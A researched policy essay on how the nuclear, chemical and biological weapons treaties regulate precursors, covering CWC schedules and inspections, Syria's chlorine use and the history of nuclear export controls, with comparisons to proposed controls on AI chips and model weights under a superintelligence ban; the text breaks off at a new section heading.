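# Precursor Controls in Weapons Treaties and What They Imply for an AI Ban

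## What the weapons treaties ban and what they leave legal

Precursor controls are rules on the things a state or an armed group would need to make a prohibited weapon. Strictly, a precursor is a chemical that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, but the word is also used for other inputs, such as enriched uranium, a centrifuge part or a laboratory method. Governments adopted these controls because the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction do not prohibit many of the steps toward making such weapons. If governments banned the most dangerous AI systems, they would likewise have to decide whether the ban should also cover the chips, algorithms and published research that developers use to build them.

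Nearly all the inputs are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and weapons uses. Uranium is the standard example. Most power reactors need fuel with a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Raising that share is called enrichment, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also make bomb material if its operators enrich it further. A state can therefore do most of the work openly and stop one step short of the banned weapon. American officials accepted this from the start. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency when the nuclear treaty went to the Senate, testified that neither enrichment nor a stockpile of fissionable material would by itself break the treaty's central ban, as long as the programme was peaceful and under international safeguards. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) reprinted the passage, and the Congressional Research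 Service (2009) appended extended remarks by Foster to a report on whether Iran had violated the treaty.

### The three prohibitions

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All other parties undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. The ban covers only the devices, so these parties may still hold enriched uranium and plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection for detecting any diversion of material to weapons. The text, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, also lets any party leave on three months' notice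 if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A state that had lawfully built enrichment plants and stockpiled enriched uranium could give notice and then start making weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, covers earlier stages of production. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, which include toxic chemicals and their precursors unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under the definitions published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections,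 a drum of precursor that is ordinary stock in a pesticide factory would be a chemical weapon if it were held for filling shells. Because intent is hard to inspect, the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that trigger declarations and inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, uses the same kind of purpose test. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment to deliver them for hostile ends. UNODA counts 189 parties. The treaty has no inspectorate and no list of agents for laboratories or customs officers to check. A party that suspects another of a violation can raise the matter with it directly or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

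The weakness of that arrangement showed early. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, reports that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. It also notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal proprietary information. Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme, since much of the equipment for growing pathogens also has medical and industrial uses, but the treaty gave nobody the job of looking. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties that the convention still offers no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

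### What a control can attach to, and who imposes it

A government can regulate the route to a weapon by controlling materials, equipment, knowledge or end use. Controls on materials have the longest history. In 1962 the British disarmament delegate Sir Michael Wright argued that the only thing unique to a nuclear weapon was the fissile material in its warhead, the plutonium and uranium-235, according to teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). Materials are also practical to control because inspectors can weigh and sample them and compare the results with the owner's records.

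Equipment is harder to classify. Under Article III of the NPT, a party may not supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) unless the material itself is under safeguards. That wording clearly covers a purpose-built centrifuge rotor, but less clearly covers the general-purpose machine tool that shaped it. The CWC instead treats equipment, and the building that houses it, as a chemical weapons production facility if it was used for the final stage of making certain chemicals or for filling munitions, with exceptions for small plants and unavoidable by-products.

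Knowledge includes designs, process recipes, software and advice from people who have done the work. The NPT's promise not to assist a weapons programme "in any way" arguably covers advice and drawings, but none of the three treaties sets up a system for licensing or inspecting knowledge. End-use controls can apply to any item, depending on what the recipient intends to do with it. The general purpose criterion is one example. Another is the catch-all control in export law, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or learns from the government, that it may serve a weapons programme. Such a rule has few gaps on paper, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of information about the buyer.

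The legal force of a control depends on who imposed it. A treaty binds the states that joined it. Supplier groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, are informal groups of exporting states. Their guidelines are political commitments to apply a common list, and a member that ignores them breaks no treaty. Companies deal directly with national export law, through licences and penalties.

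Governments disagree about how far the treaties require national controls. The United States has maintained, in a statement reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, that nuclear-weapon states can meet their duty not to assist proliferation only by running comprehensive and effective export controls. Article I of the NPT does not mention export controls, so the United States is inferring this requirement from the duty. The inference is reasonable, because a government that let its firms sell freely to a weapons programme could hardly claim to be giving no assistance.

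### Why controls move upstream

Controls move upstream when they cover inputs as well as the finished weapon. The Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal argued for this in Geneva in February 1966, during the NPT negotiations. She compared the development of a nuclear weapon to "a long ladder with many rungs" and asked which rung it would be reasonable and feasible to block. She thought a ban on only the final act of manufacture would come late in the process.

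One reason to control an earlier stage of production is that the finished weapon is hard to detect. A warhead or a store of shells takes up little room, and a state that has broken a treaty will hide it. Production plants are larger and need supplies, which gives inspectors more to look for, but inspectors can still miss them. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors established the violations afterwards, according to Wasil and colleagues.

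On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the Israeli and US bombing campaign against Iranian nuclear sites began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors can evidently lose track of even a declared plant when its owner refuses access. Still, the IAEA knows the plant exists and can demand access to it specifically, which it could not do for an undeclared bomb workshop.

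Another reason is that the last step is short. Once a state has enough bomb-grade material, the remaining work needs far less industrial equipment than enrichment did, and other governments may have little time to react. In October 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director-general of the IAEA, therefore proposed that enrichment, and the reprocessing of spent fuel to extract plutonium, should take place only in facilities under multinational control. The International Peace Institute (2010) still described this as a long-term goal.

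The last step can be even shorter in chemical weapons. A binary munition carries two less dangerous chemicals that combine into the toxic agent inside the weapon, so a ban limited to finished agents might not cover the stored munition. The CWC's definition of a precursor therefore includes the key component of a binary system, the chemical that reacts rapidly and does most to determine the toxicity of the product. Similarly, a chemical can qualify for Schedule 1, the strictest of the three lists, if it could be used in the "final single technological stage" of making another chemical on that list (OPCW, 2019).

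Requiring a licence for a chemical gives weapons makers a reason to find a synthesis that starts from an unlisted one, or to buy the listed chemical's ingredients and make it themselves. The drafters of the chemical and biological treaties foresaw this. The CWC defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical "by whatever method", and the BWC covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production. This wording closes the legal gap but does little to help customs officers, who need names to check against shipping documents. Officials therefore add the substitute to the list, and weapons makers then tend to turn to a chemical one step earlier in the synthesis.

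### What holds them back

The earlier in a weapon's production a control applies, the more lawful users it affects. A filled nerve-gas shell has little use outside a weapons programme, but many firms use solvents, reactor vessels and pumps. Jean Pascal Zanders, in a paper on the trade provisions of the CWC, observed that arms control increasingly regulates legitimate civilian activity, which raises fears for economic and social development. These controls burden people who have done nothing wrong, and those people and their governments have good reason to resist.

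Treaty language also supports them. Article IV of the NPT affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article III requires even the safeguards to avoid hampering economic and technological development. Article XI of the CWC and Article X of the BWC make similar promises. The CWC's parties also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and would impede trade and scientific knowledge in chemistry.

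These clauses are part of the bargain because states that give up a weapon expect access to the civilian technology in return. Wasil and colleagues conclude that such shared benefits help attract members. The clauses also give critics grounds to attack any control that goes beyond the treaty. Zanders believes the Australia Group widened the rift between North and South by insisting on keeping its own export controls outside the CWC. The dispute continues over biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that at August 2026 talks on strengthening the BWC, some governments prioritized access to materials, technology and expertise, while others defended their sovereign right to refuse risky transfers.

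Suppliers outside the regime also limit what these controls can achieve. The export rule in Article III of the NPT binds only parties to the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. A buyer refused by one country can try a seller in another, or learn to make the item at home. Almost every state has joined the chemical and biological treaties, so the problem there is less non-members than members that stay out of the supplier groups and do not apply the groups' lists. Joining a group does not guarantee cooperation either. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, make decisions by consensus, and other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

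### The meaning of an AI ban

An AI ban here means a prohibition on building AI far more capable than people, which many researchers call superintelligence. Nobody can inspect a system that does not yet exist, so drafters usually write the prohibition as a limit on training. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data or tasks. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working system. Training the largest models takes many specialised chips, and a limit can cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use. The candidate precursors are the chips, the equipment that makes them, the weights of existing models, the algorithms that make training more efficient, and the published research from which developers learn those algorithms.

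Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken controls on high-end AI chips to those on fissile material and chemical precursors, and they want states to track the chips and stop smuggling. They aim to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, which is narrower than a ban, and they expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. They also stress that AI has uses in virtually every sector, which suggests that civilian demand would be at least as great an obstacle to chip controls as it has been to chemical controls.

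Model weights fit the comparison less well. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as sensitive information to protect from theft, but they are also a finished product that anyone with enough chips can run, and a developer can use them as the starting point for a stronger model. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

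## How the Chemical Weapons Convention controls precursors

Of the three treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules on precursors. Its ban rests on the general purpose criterion, under which a chemical's status depends on what the holder intends and on whether the types and quantities fit a permitted use. The convention's three schedules serve the narrower purpose of determining which chemicals states must declare, which plants OPCW inspectors may routinely visit, and which exports governments must limit. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

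The ban's definitions are very broad. Article II, as published by the OPCW, treats as toxic any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. It sets no minimum toxicity, so it covers chlorine, nicotine and many medicines at a high enough dose. It also counts precursors from any stage of production, which extends the ban to a large part of what the chemical industry sells. These chemicals are legal only because of the exemption for permitted purposes. The condition about types and quantities means inspectors don't have to rely on what an owner says about intent. They can weigh a stock and compare it with what the laboratory or factory could plausibly use.

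The definition covers toxic chemicals even when they are not in the schedules, as a case from 2026 illustrates. In February, five European governments announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died with epibatidine in his body and that it had poisoned him. Epibatidine is a frog toxin that chemists have also synthesised since the 1990s in a failed search for painkillers. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, but it appears in none of the schedules. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under Article II, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

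### What the three schedules contain

Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an illustrated guide for diplomats, shows 47 entries, 28 of them for precursors. Many entries cover a family of compounds. The entry that includes sarin, for example, covers every variant whose side groups fall within stated limits, so a chemist cannot avoid the controls by making a small change to the molecule.

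The criteria for listing a chemical weigh its danger against its civilian use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that have served as weapons, closely resemble a listed agent, are toxic enough to be used as weapons, or are last-stage precursors. It includes sarin, sulfur mustard and ricin. The guide lists "nothing" under civilian products for all four Schedule 1 precursors. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and textile dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and cement.

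The volume of trade therefore affects a chemical's classification as much as its toxicity does. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules, because plastics makers use so much of it. Governments take the criteria into account but have no formula for combining them, so a chemical can meet several and stay off the lists.

Trade limits follow the same order, as two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar, explain in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. A party may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another party and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass it on. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment. No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes.

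Schedule 2 chemicals have no such cap, but since April 2000 parties may not trade them with states outside the convention, apart from some low-concentration products and packaged consumer goods. Parties may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to those states if the receiving government certifies the end use and end user and promises not to re-export the chemicals. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with encouraging states to join, which is plausible because a country with a chemical industry loses suppliers by staying out.

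Customs records are a weak check on these rules. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) listed the trade that governments declared for 2023: 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Of the 807 Schedule 2 and 3 transfers above the declaration threshold, 567 (70%) had discrepancies in their declarations. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute such discrepancies to causes like clerical errors, differing treatment of mixtures, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. Most are probably innocent, but there are so many that a diverted shipment would be hard to notice.

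### Thresholds, and plants that make nothing on the lists

Under the convention, a site must be declared to the OPCW if it handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. For most categories of chemical, inspectors may visit if the quantity exceeds a second, higher threshold.

| Category | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams a year for medical or research laboratories; any amount for protective work | Same as for declaration |
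| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | 100 kg a year (1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 tonne (10 kg for BZ) |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

According to guidance from the UK government (2025), the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds. They apply to any plant that produces, processes or consumes the chemical, whereas for Schedule 3 only production counts. If a cosmetics factory buys 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, only the plant that made it has to be declared.

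A plant that makes 0.6 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor a year for the dye trade is below the one-tonne threshold, so it needs no site declaration and faces no routine inspection. Its output may still count in national statistics. Under UK government guidance, any organisation that produced a Schedule 2 chemical during the year should report it for the national total, though the report does not in itself open the site to inspectors.

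At 5 tonnes a year, the government must declare the site to the OPCW. It has to send figures for past production by the end of March and report the next year's plans about two months before that year begins. The OPCW has no right to make routine inspections at this level. At 12 tonnes, the plant is above the 10-tonne threshold for routine inspection, so the OPCW can send a team at 48 hours' notice to check the records and look for signs of diversion.

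Cutting output does not end these duties at once. The *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-2*, published by India's national authority, the NACWC, says a site counts if a plant there passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to pass it in the next. If a plant made 12 tonnes in one year and 0.6 tonnes a year after that, its site would still have these duties for three more years.

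The ban depends on what a chemical is for, not how much of it there is, so a stock of 0.6 tonnes is illegal if someone keeps it for making weapons, and 12 tonnes for dye is legal. The thresholds only direct a small inspectorate toward the larger sites. National police and licensing officers handle the smaller producers.

The convention also covers factories that make no listed chemicals. Their category, "other chemical production facilities", is for plants that make discrete organic chemicals, which NACWC's *Threshold Discrete Organic Chemicals (DOC)* defines as all carbon compounds except oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates. Stricter thresholds apply to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which occur in many of the listed agents. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

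This rule exists because of what such a plant could make. A factory that produces phosphorus-based pesticides may have reactors, ventilation and staff that are also suited to making nerve agents. India's authority, the NACWC, tells companies that these facilities are declarable because somebody could easily misuse them. A control based on capability reaches further upstream than any list of precursors, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which chemical a weapons maker would choose.

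### Where the inspections fall

The category for unlisted chemicals is now the largest part of the inspection system. The site figures come from the OPCW's report on 2024, and the 2025 inspection figures come from the director-general's statement of March 2026.

| Category | Declared sites, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
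| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

Plants in the "other" category received 65% of industry inspections in 2025. Ordinary industry as a whole, which also includes Schedule 2 and 3 sites, received about 95%. Inspections of "other" plants are shorter than Schedule 2 inspections. In 2024 they took about eight inspector-days on average, compared with 18 for Schedule 2, so the "other" plants used roughly half of the time that inspectors spent on industry.

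Inspectors seldom visit any one company. At the 2025 rate, they would visit a plant in the "other" category about once every 34 years on average, and a Schedule 2 site about once every five. The convention also limits the inspections a country must accept at Schedule 3 and "other" sites to a combined 20 a year, or fewer if the country has few sites. A country with 1,000 such sites would therefore have to accept visits to at most 2% of them in any year.

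Inspectors mostly find poor paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no unresolved uncertainties about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, 108 led to requests for fuller declarations, and three teams arrived at plants that turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in the declarations. Inspectors took samples on only six of the 200 visits. These results are reassuring about declared sites, but they don't cover secret programmes, which a state would not declare.

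Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 again for 2027. In March 2026 the director-general warned that travel costs, security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the organisation from completing the year's plan. Declarations are often late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states reported relevant activities for 2024, and 21 of them missed the deadline.

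The convention provides for challenge inspections when a party suspects an undeclared site. Any party can demand one at short notice anywhere in another party's territory, and the target cannot refuse unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), no state had ever requested one. Verification has therefore relied mostly on routine inspections of declared industry, although challenge inspections are best suited to determining what a hidden plant is for.

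### How the lists change

Amending the convention itself is very difficult because a single negative vote at an amendment conference can defeat a proposal. Changes to the schedules follow an easier procedure under Article XV. A party sends its proposal to the director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties.

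Governments first completed this procedure for a chemical in 2019, prompted by the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, and the schedules did not include it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents, and Russia made its own proposal. The Conference approved both proposals in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020 and added four entries to Schedule 1, three for Novichok-type agents and one for a group of carbamate nerve agents.

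The attack was already illegal, since poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Listing the agents in Schedule 1 subjected them to the one-tonne cap, the duty to declare production and, as Rautenbach and Kumar point out, the schedule's transfer rules for the first time. The amendment made it easier to detect a future programme, or at least to accuse a state of concealing one, because undeclared possession became a violation that inspectors could establish without proving intent.

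### Chlorine in Syria

A plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare under any of the four categories, even though armies used chlorine as a weapon in 1915. Industry now makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for plastics, water treatment and other uses. Chlorine's history as a weapon and its large civilian market match two of the criteria for Schedule 3, but governments never listed it. The rule on organic chemicals does not cover it either, because chlorine contains no carbon.

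Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but its air force later dropped industrial chlorine cylinders on opposition areas. OPCW investigators attributed the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, to the Syrian air force. In January 2026 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one cylinder in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. A fact-finding mission had earlier identified the weapon as a chlorine cylinder.

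Chlorine's absence from the schedules gave Syria no legal defence, because the ban does not depend on them. If it did, Syria could have argued that it had used an ordinary industrial product. A cylinder of chlorine is lawful at a waterworks, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on people. In 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation for failing to meet its obligations.

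The purpose test did not prevent the attacks, and attributing the one at Kafr Zeita took more than nine years. The Assad government kept the investigators who identify perpetrators out of the country until it fell in December 2024. Listing chlorine would probably not have helped much, because Syria also hid activities involving chemicals and sites that it clearly had to declare. Of the 26 problems that the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations, 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. When inspectors visited a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine precursor containers and 75 undeclared cylinders, the containers were empty and the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a scrapyard.

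### What limits the controls

The purposes the convention permits are the main limit on what the OPCW can control. Defence laboratories may make small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes, and police may use tear gas. The law enforcement exemption is hard to supervise. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared holding riot control agents. The convention forbids using these agents as a method of warfare, but it does not require holders to accept regular inspections of their stocks, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Laboratories working for the OPCW have nevertheless confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine collected near the front line.

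Governments can narrow a permitted purpose without adding a chemical to a schedule. In 2021 the Conference decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, is not consistent with the convention, even when police do it. Hospitals depend on fentanyl, so listing it in Schedule 1 would have been very disruptive, but the decision restricted only one way of using it and did not affect medicine. Verification is again the weakness. In November 2025 the director-general warned that cheaper and easier production of synthetic opioids threatens the inspection regime.

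Article XI, which covers trade and development, gives parties the right to research, produce, acquire and exchange chemicals for peaceful purposes. They may not use the convention to justify measures it does not provide for, and they must review their existing trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's aims. States that keep stricter export controls than the schedules require answer critics by citing their duty never to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. The text gives both sides some support, because it grants the trade rights but makes them subject to the rest of the convention.

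Confidentiality rules limit what inspectors may see and disclose. The convention requires the OPCW to avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical activity and has a separate annex on protecting confidential information. A company can shield a process that has no bearing on compliance if it answers the inspectors' questions another way. Governments can also request confidentiality. The OPCW's report on 2024 lists eight states that once declared chemical weapons, but identifies one only as "a State Party" because that government asked for its name to be kept secret. These protections helped make inspection acceptable to industry, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how thorough a particular inspection was.

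### Whether the purpose test kept the lists short

The schedules have grown from 43 entries to 47 since 1997. Over the same period, governments dealt with chlorine, tear gas, fentanyl and epibatidine under the purpose test or through decisions about permitted uses. The test prohibits using a chemical as a weapon whether or not it is listed. Without the test, each case would have created pressure to add a chemical to the schedules, and adding chlorine or fentanyl would have burdened waterworks suppliers or hospitals.

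Political reluctance, as well as good drafting, helped keep the lists short. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before the convention opened for signature, but governments did not list the agents until after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. Some officials worried that listing them publicly would spread knowledge of their structures.

The purpose test also depends on national law, because police and prosecutors have to apply it to companies and individuals. In November 2025 the director-general reported that 131 parties had comprehensive legislation, while 62 had only partial measures or none. In those 62 countries, a person who stockpiles an unlisted chemical for an attack may not be committing the offence that the convention requires governments to create.

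Officials who license exports or check cargo still need lists of named chemicals, since they can rarely establish what a buyer intends. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* extends the licence requirement beyond Schedule 1 chemicals to others that share a chemical structure with them. The Australia Group's list has more precursors than the schedules do, but Belgian firms still shipped isopropanol, a common solvent that can also be used to make sarin, to Syria after it had joined the convention.

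## How nuclear controls moved from bomb material to enrichment equipment

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers inputs in much less detail than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and only one clause deals with production equipment. Exporting governments and the IAEA added the remaining controls over about forty years, usually after a country had found a gap in the existing ones. Enrichment became their main concern because most of the effort of making bomb-grade uranium goes into the first few percentage points of enrichment, which are also needed to make fuel for power stations.

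### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and a residue, the tails, that is poorer in it. The formula gives each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

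This value is zero for an even mixture and rises as either isotope comes to dominate. The separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. Since no uranium-235 is lost, F = P(p − w)/(f − w), and W = F − P. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* notes that the unit measures effort, not energy. The unit is useful because, according to notes from MIT, separative work in an ideal plant is proportional to the energy and capital required, and so to cost.

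Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. To make one kilogram of uranium at 90%, a typical level for weapons, a plant needs 218 kg of natural uranium as feed and leaves 217 kg of tails, if the tails contain 0.3%. The work is 1 × 1.76 + 217 × 5.77 − 218 × 4.87, or about 193 SWU using unrounded values. The same formula gives the work already done when the uranium reaches each lower level.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed to end with 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far | Share of total work |
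|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 24.2 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The early steps take the most work because the plant has to process so much uranium. By the time the product reaches 4%, the plant has discarded almost nine-tenths of the original mass as tails, so the later steps handle much less material. A plant that would need a year to produce a given amount of 90% uranium from natural uranium would need about four months starting from 4% material, five weeks from 20%, and about nine days from 60%, ignoring the time to rearrange the equipment.

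Iran's stockpile shows the effect. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had about 9,040 kg of enriched uranium in the form used for enrichment, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. That portion was only 5% of the mass, but it represented about half of the separative work in the stock if each batch was at the top of its reported range.

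A rule that applied only to 90% uranium would thus leave most of the enrichment work unregulated, but a ban on all enrichment would also prohibit making fuel for most of the world's reactors. Governments try to avoid both outcomes by regulating who may have enrichment equipment and on what terms.

### From material to "especially designed" equipment

Article III.2 of the NPT (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*) covers exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but does not name any. An exporter reading the treaty in 1970 could not have known whether a particular pump or pressure vessel counted.

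Fifteen supplier states settled the question between 1971 and 1974, according to a working paper at the United Nations (2015). Some had not yet joined the treaty. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger. The committee could not bind anyone. By its own account, members exchanged notes that amounted to unilateral declarations, each promising to apply the understandings through its own export law. Most also wrote identical letters to the IAEA, which circulated them in September 1974.

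The understandings consist of two memoranda, one on nuclear material and the other on plants and equipment. The second memorandum's categories now include reactors, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and enrichment, according to a paper at the United Nations (2005). Officials call the two memoranda the trigger list, because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA safeguards. Like the chemical schedules, the list does not prohibit anything, and a buyer can have a listed item by accepting inspection.

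Governments wanted the list to be short. British officials in particular worked to limit it to plainly sensitive items, according to the archive's summary of a 1979 Foreign Office file, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). The list included complete reactors and components that a reactor could not run without and a customs officer could readily identify. It excluded primary coolant pumps and casks for shipping spent fuel. This approach avoided holding up trade and made clear to exporters what was controlled, but it left out equipment that nuclear plants need and other industries also use.

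The list also became outdated. The Zangger Committee recalls in its history that the NPT's 1985 review conference said improvements to the list should take account of advances in technology. The first full revision came in 1990, by which time developments in nuclear technology had made parts of the equipment memorandum unclear, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification.

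### What India and Iraq exposed

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty obligation. France, a major exporter, had not joined either and took no part in the Zangger Committee.

The main exporters, now including France, began meeting in London in 1975 as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published their guidelines in 1978. The guidelines had a trigger list much like Zangger's, but they also covered technology, meaning the designs and know-how for a plant. They asked suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers that accepted inspection. A country that bought an enrichment plant was to promise not to enrich above 20% without the supplier's consent,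 either in that plant or in any it later built with the same technology.

That promise moved the control from the item to copies of it, which matters for anything a buyer can learn to reproduce. The 20% limit was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a plant that stays within it can do nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade.

The next revision followed the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its declared sites. After the war they discovered a large undeclared weapons programme. Iraq had bought machine tools, special metals and electronics from Western firms. The trigger list did not cover most of these goods because they were not specially made for nuclear work. Iraq had also revived electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that few officials were watching for. The United States had used it in the 1940s and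 then abandoned it as inefficient.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group reconvened in 1991 after more than a decade without a full meeting, and the next year it adopted a second list, for dual-use goods. It also agreed to make major nuclear sales only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material, not just the item sold. The summary of a British meeting record, *Pages 79-80 from FCO 177-96* (2023), describes suppliers trying to bring their older trigger list into line with the Zangger Committee's while a separate working group dealt with dual-use goods. The United States suggested that the Zangger list might eventually become a subset of the group's own.

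The dual-use list could not work like the trigger list, because inspectors can put a reactor vessel under safeguards but could not follow every precision lathe in a car factory. Suppliers therefore agreed to refuse a dual-use sale if the goods were for uninspected nuclear work or if there was an unacceptable risk of diversion. Licensing officers had to judge the buyer, using end-use statements and whatever intelligence they had. Catch-all rules later extended this judgement to unlisted goods.

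### Inspectors reach the workshops

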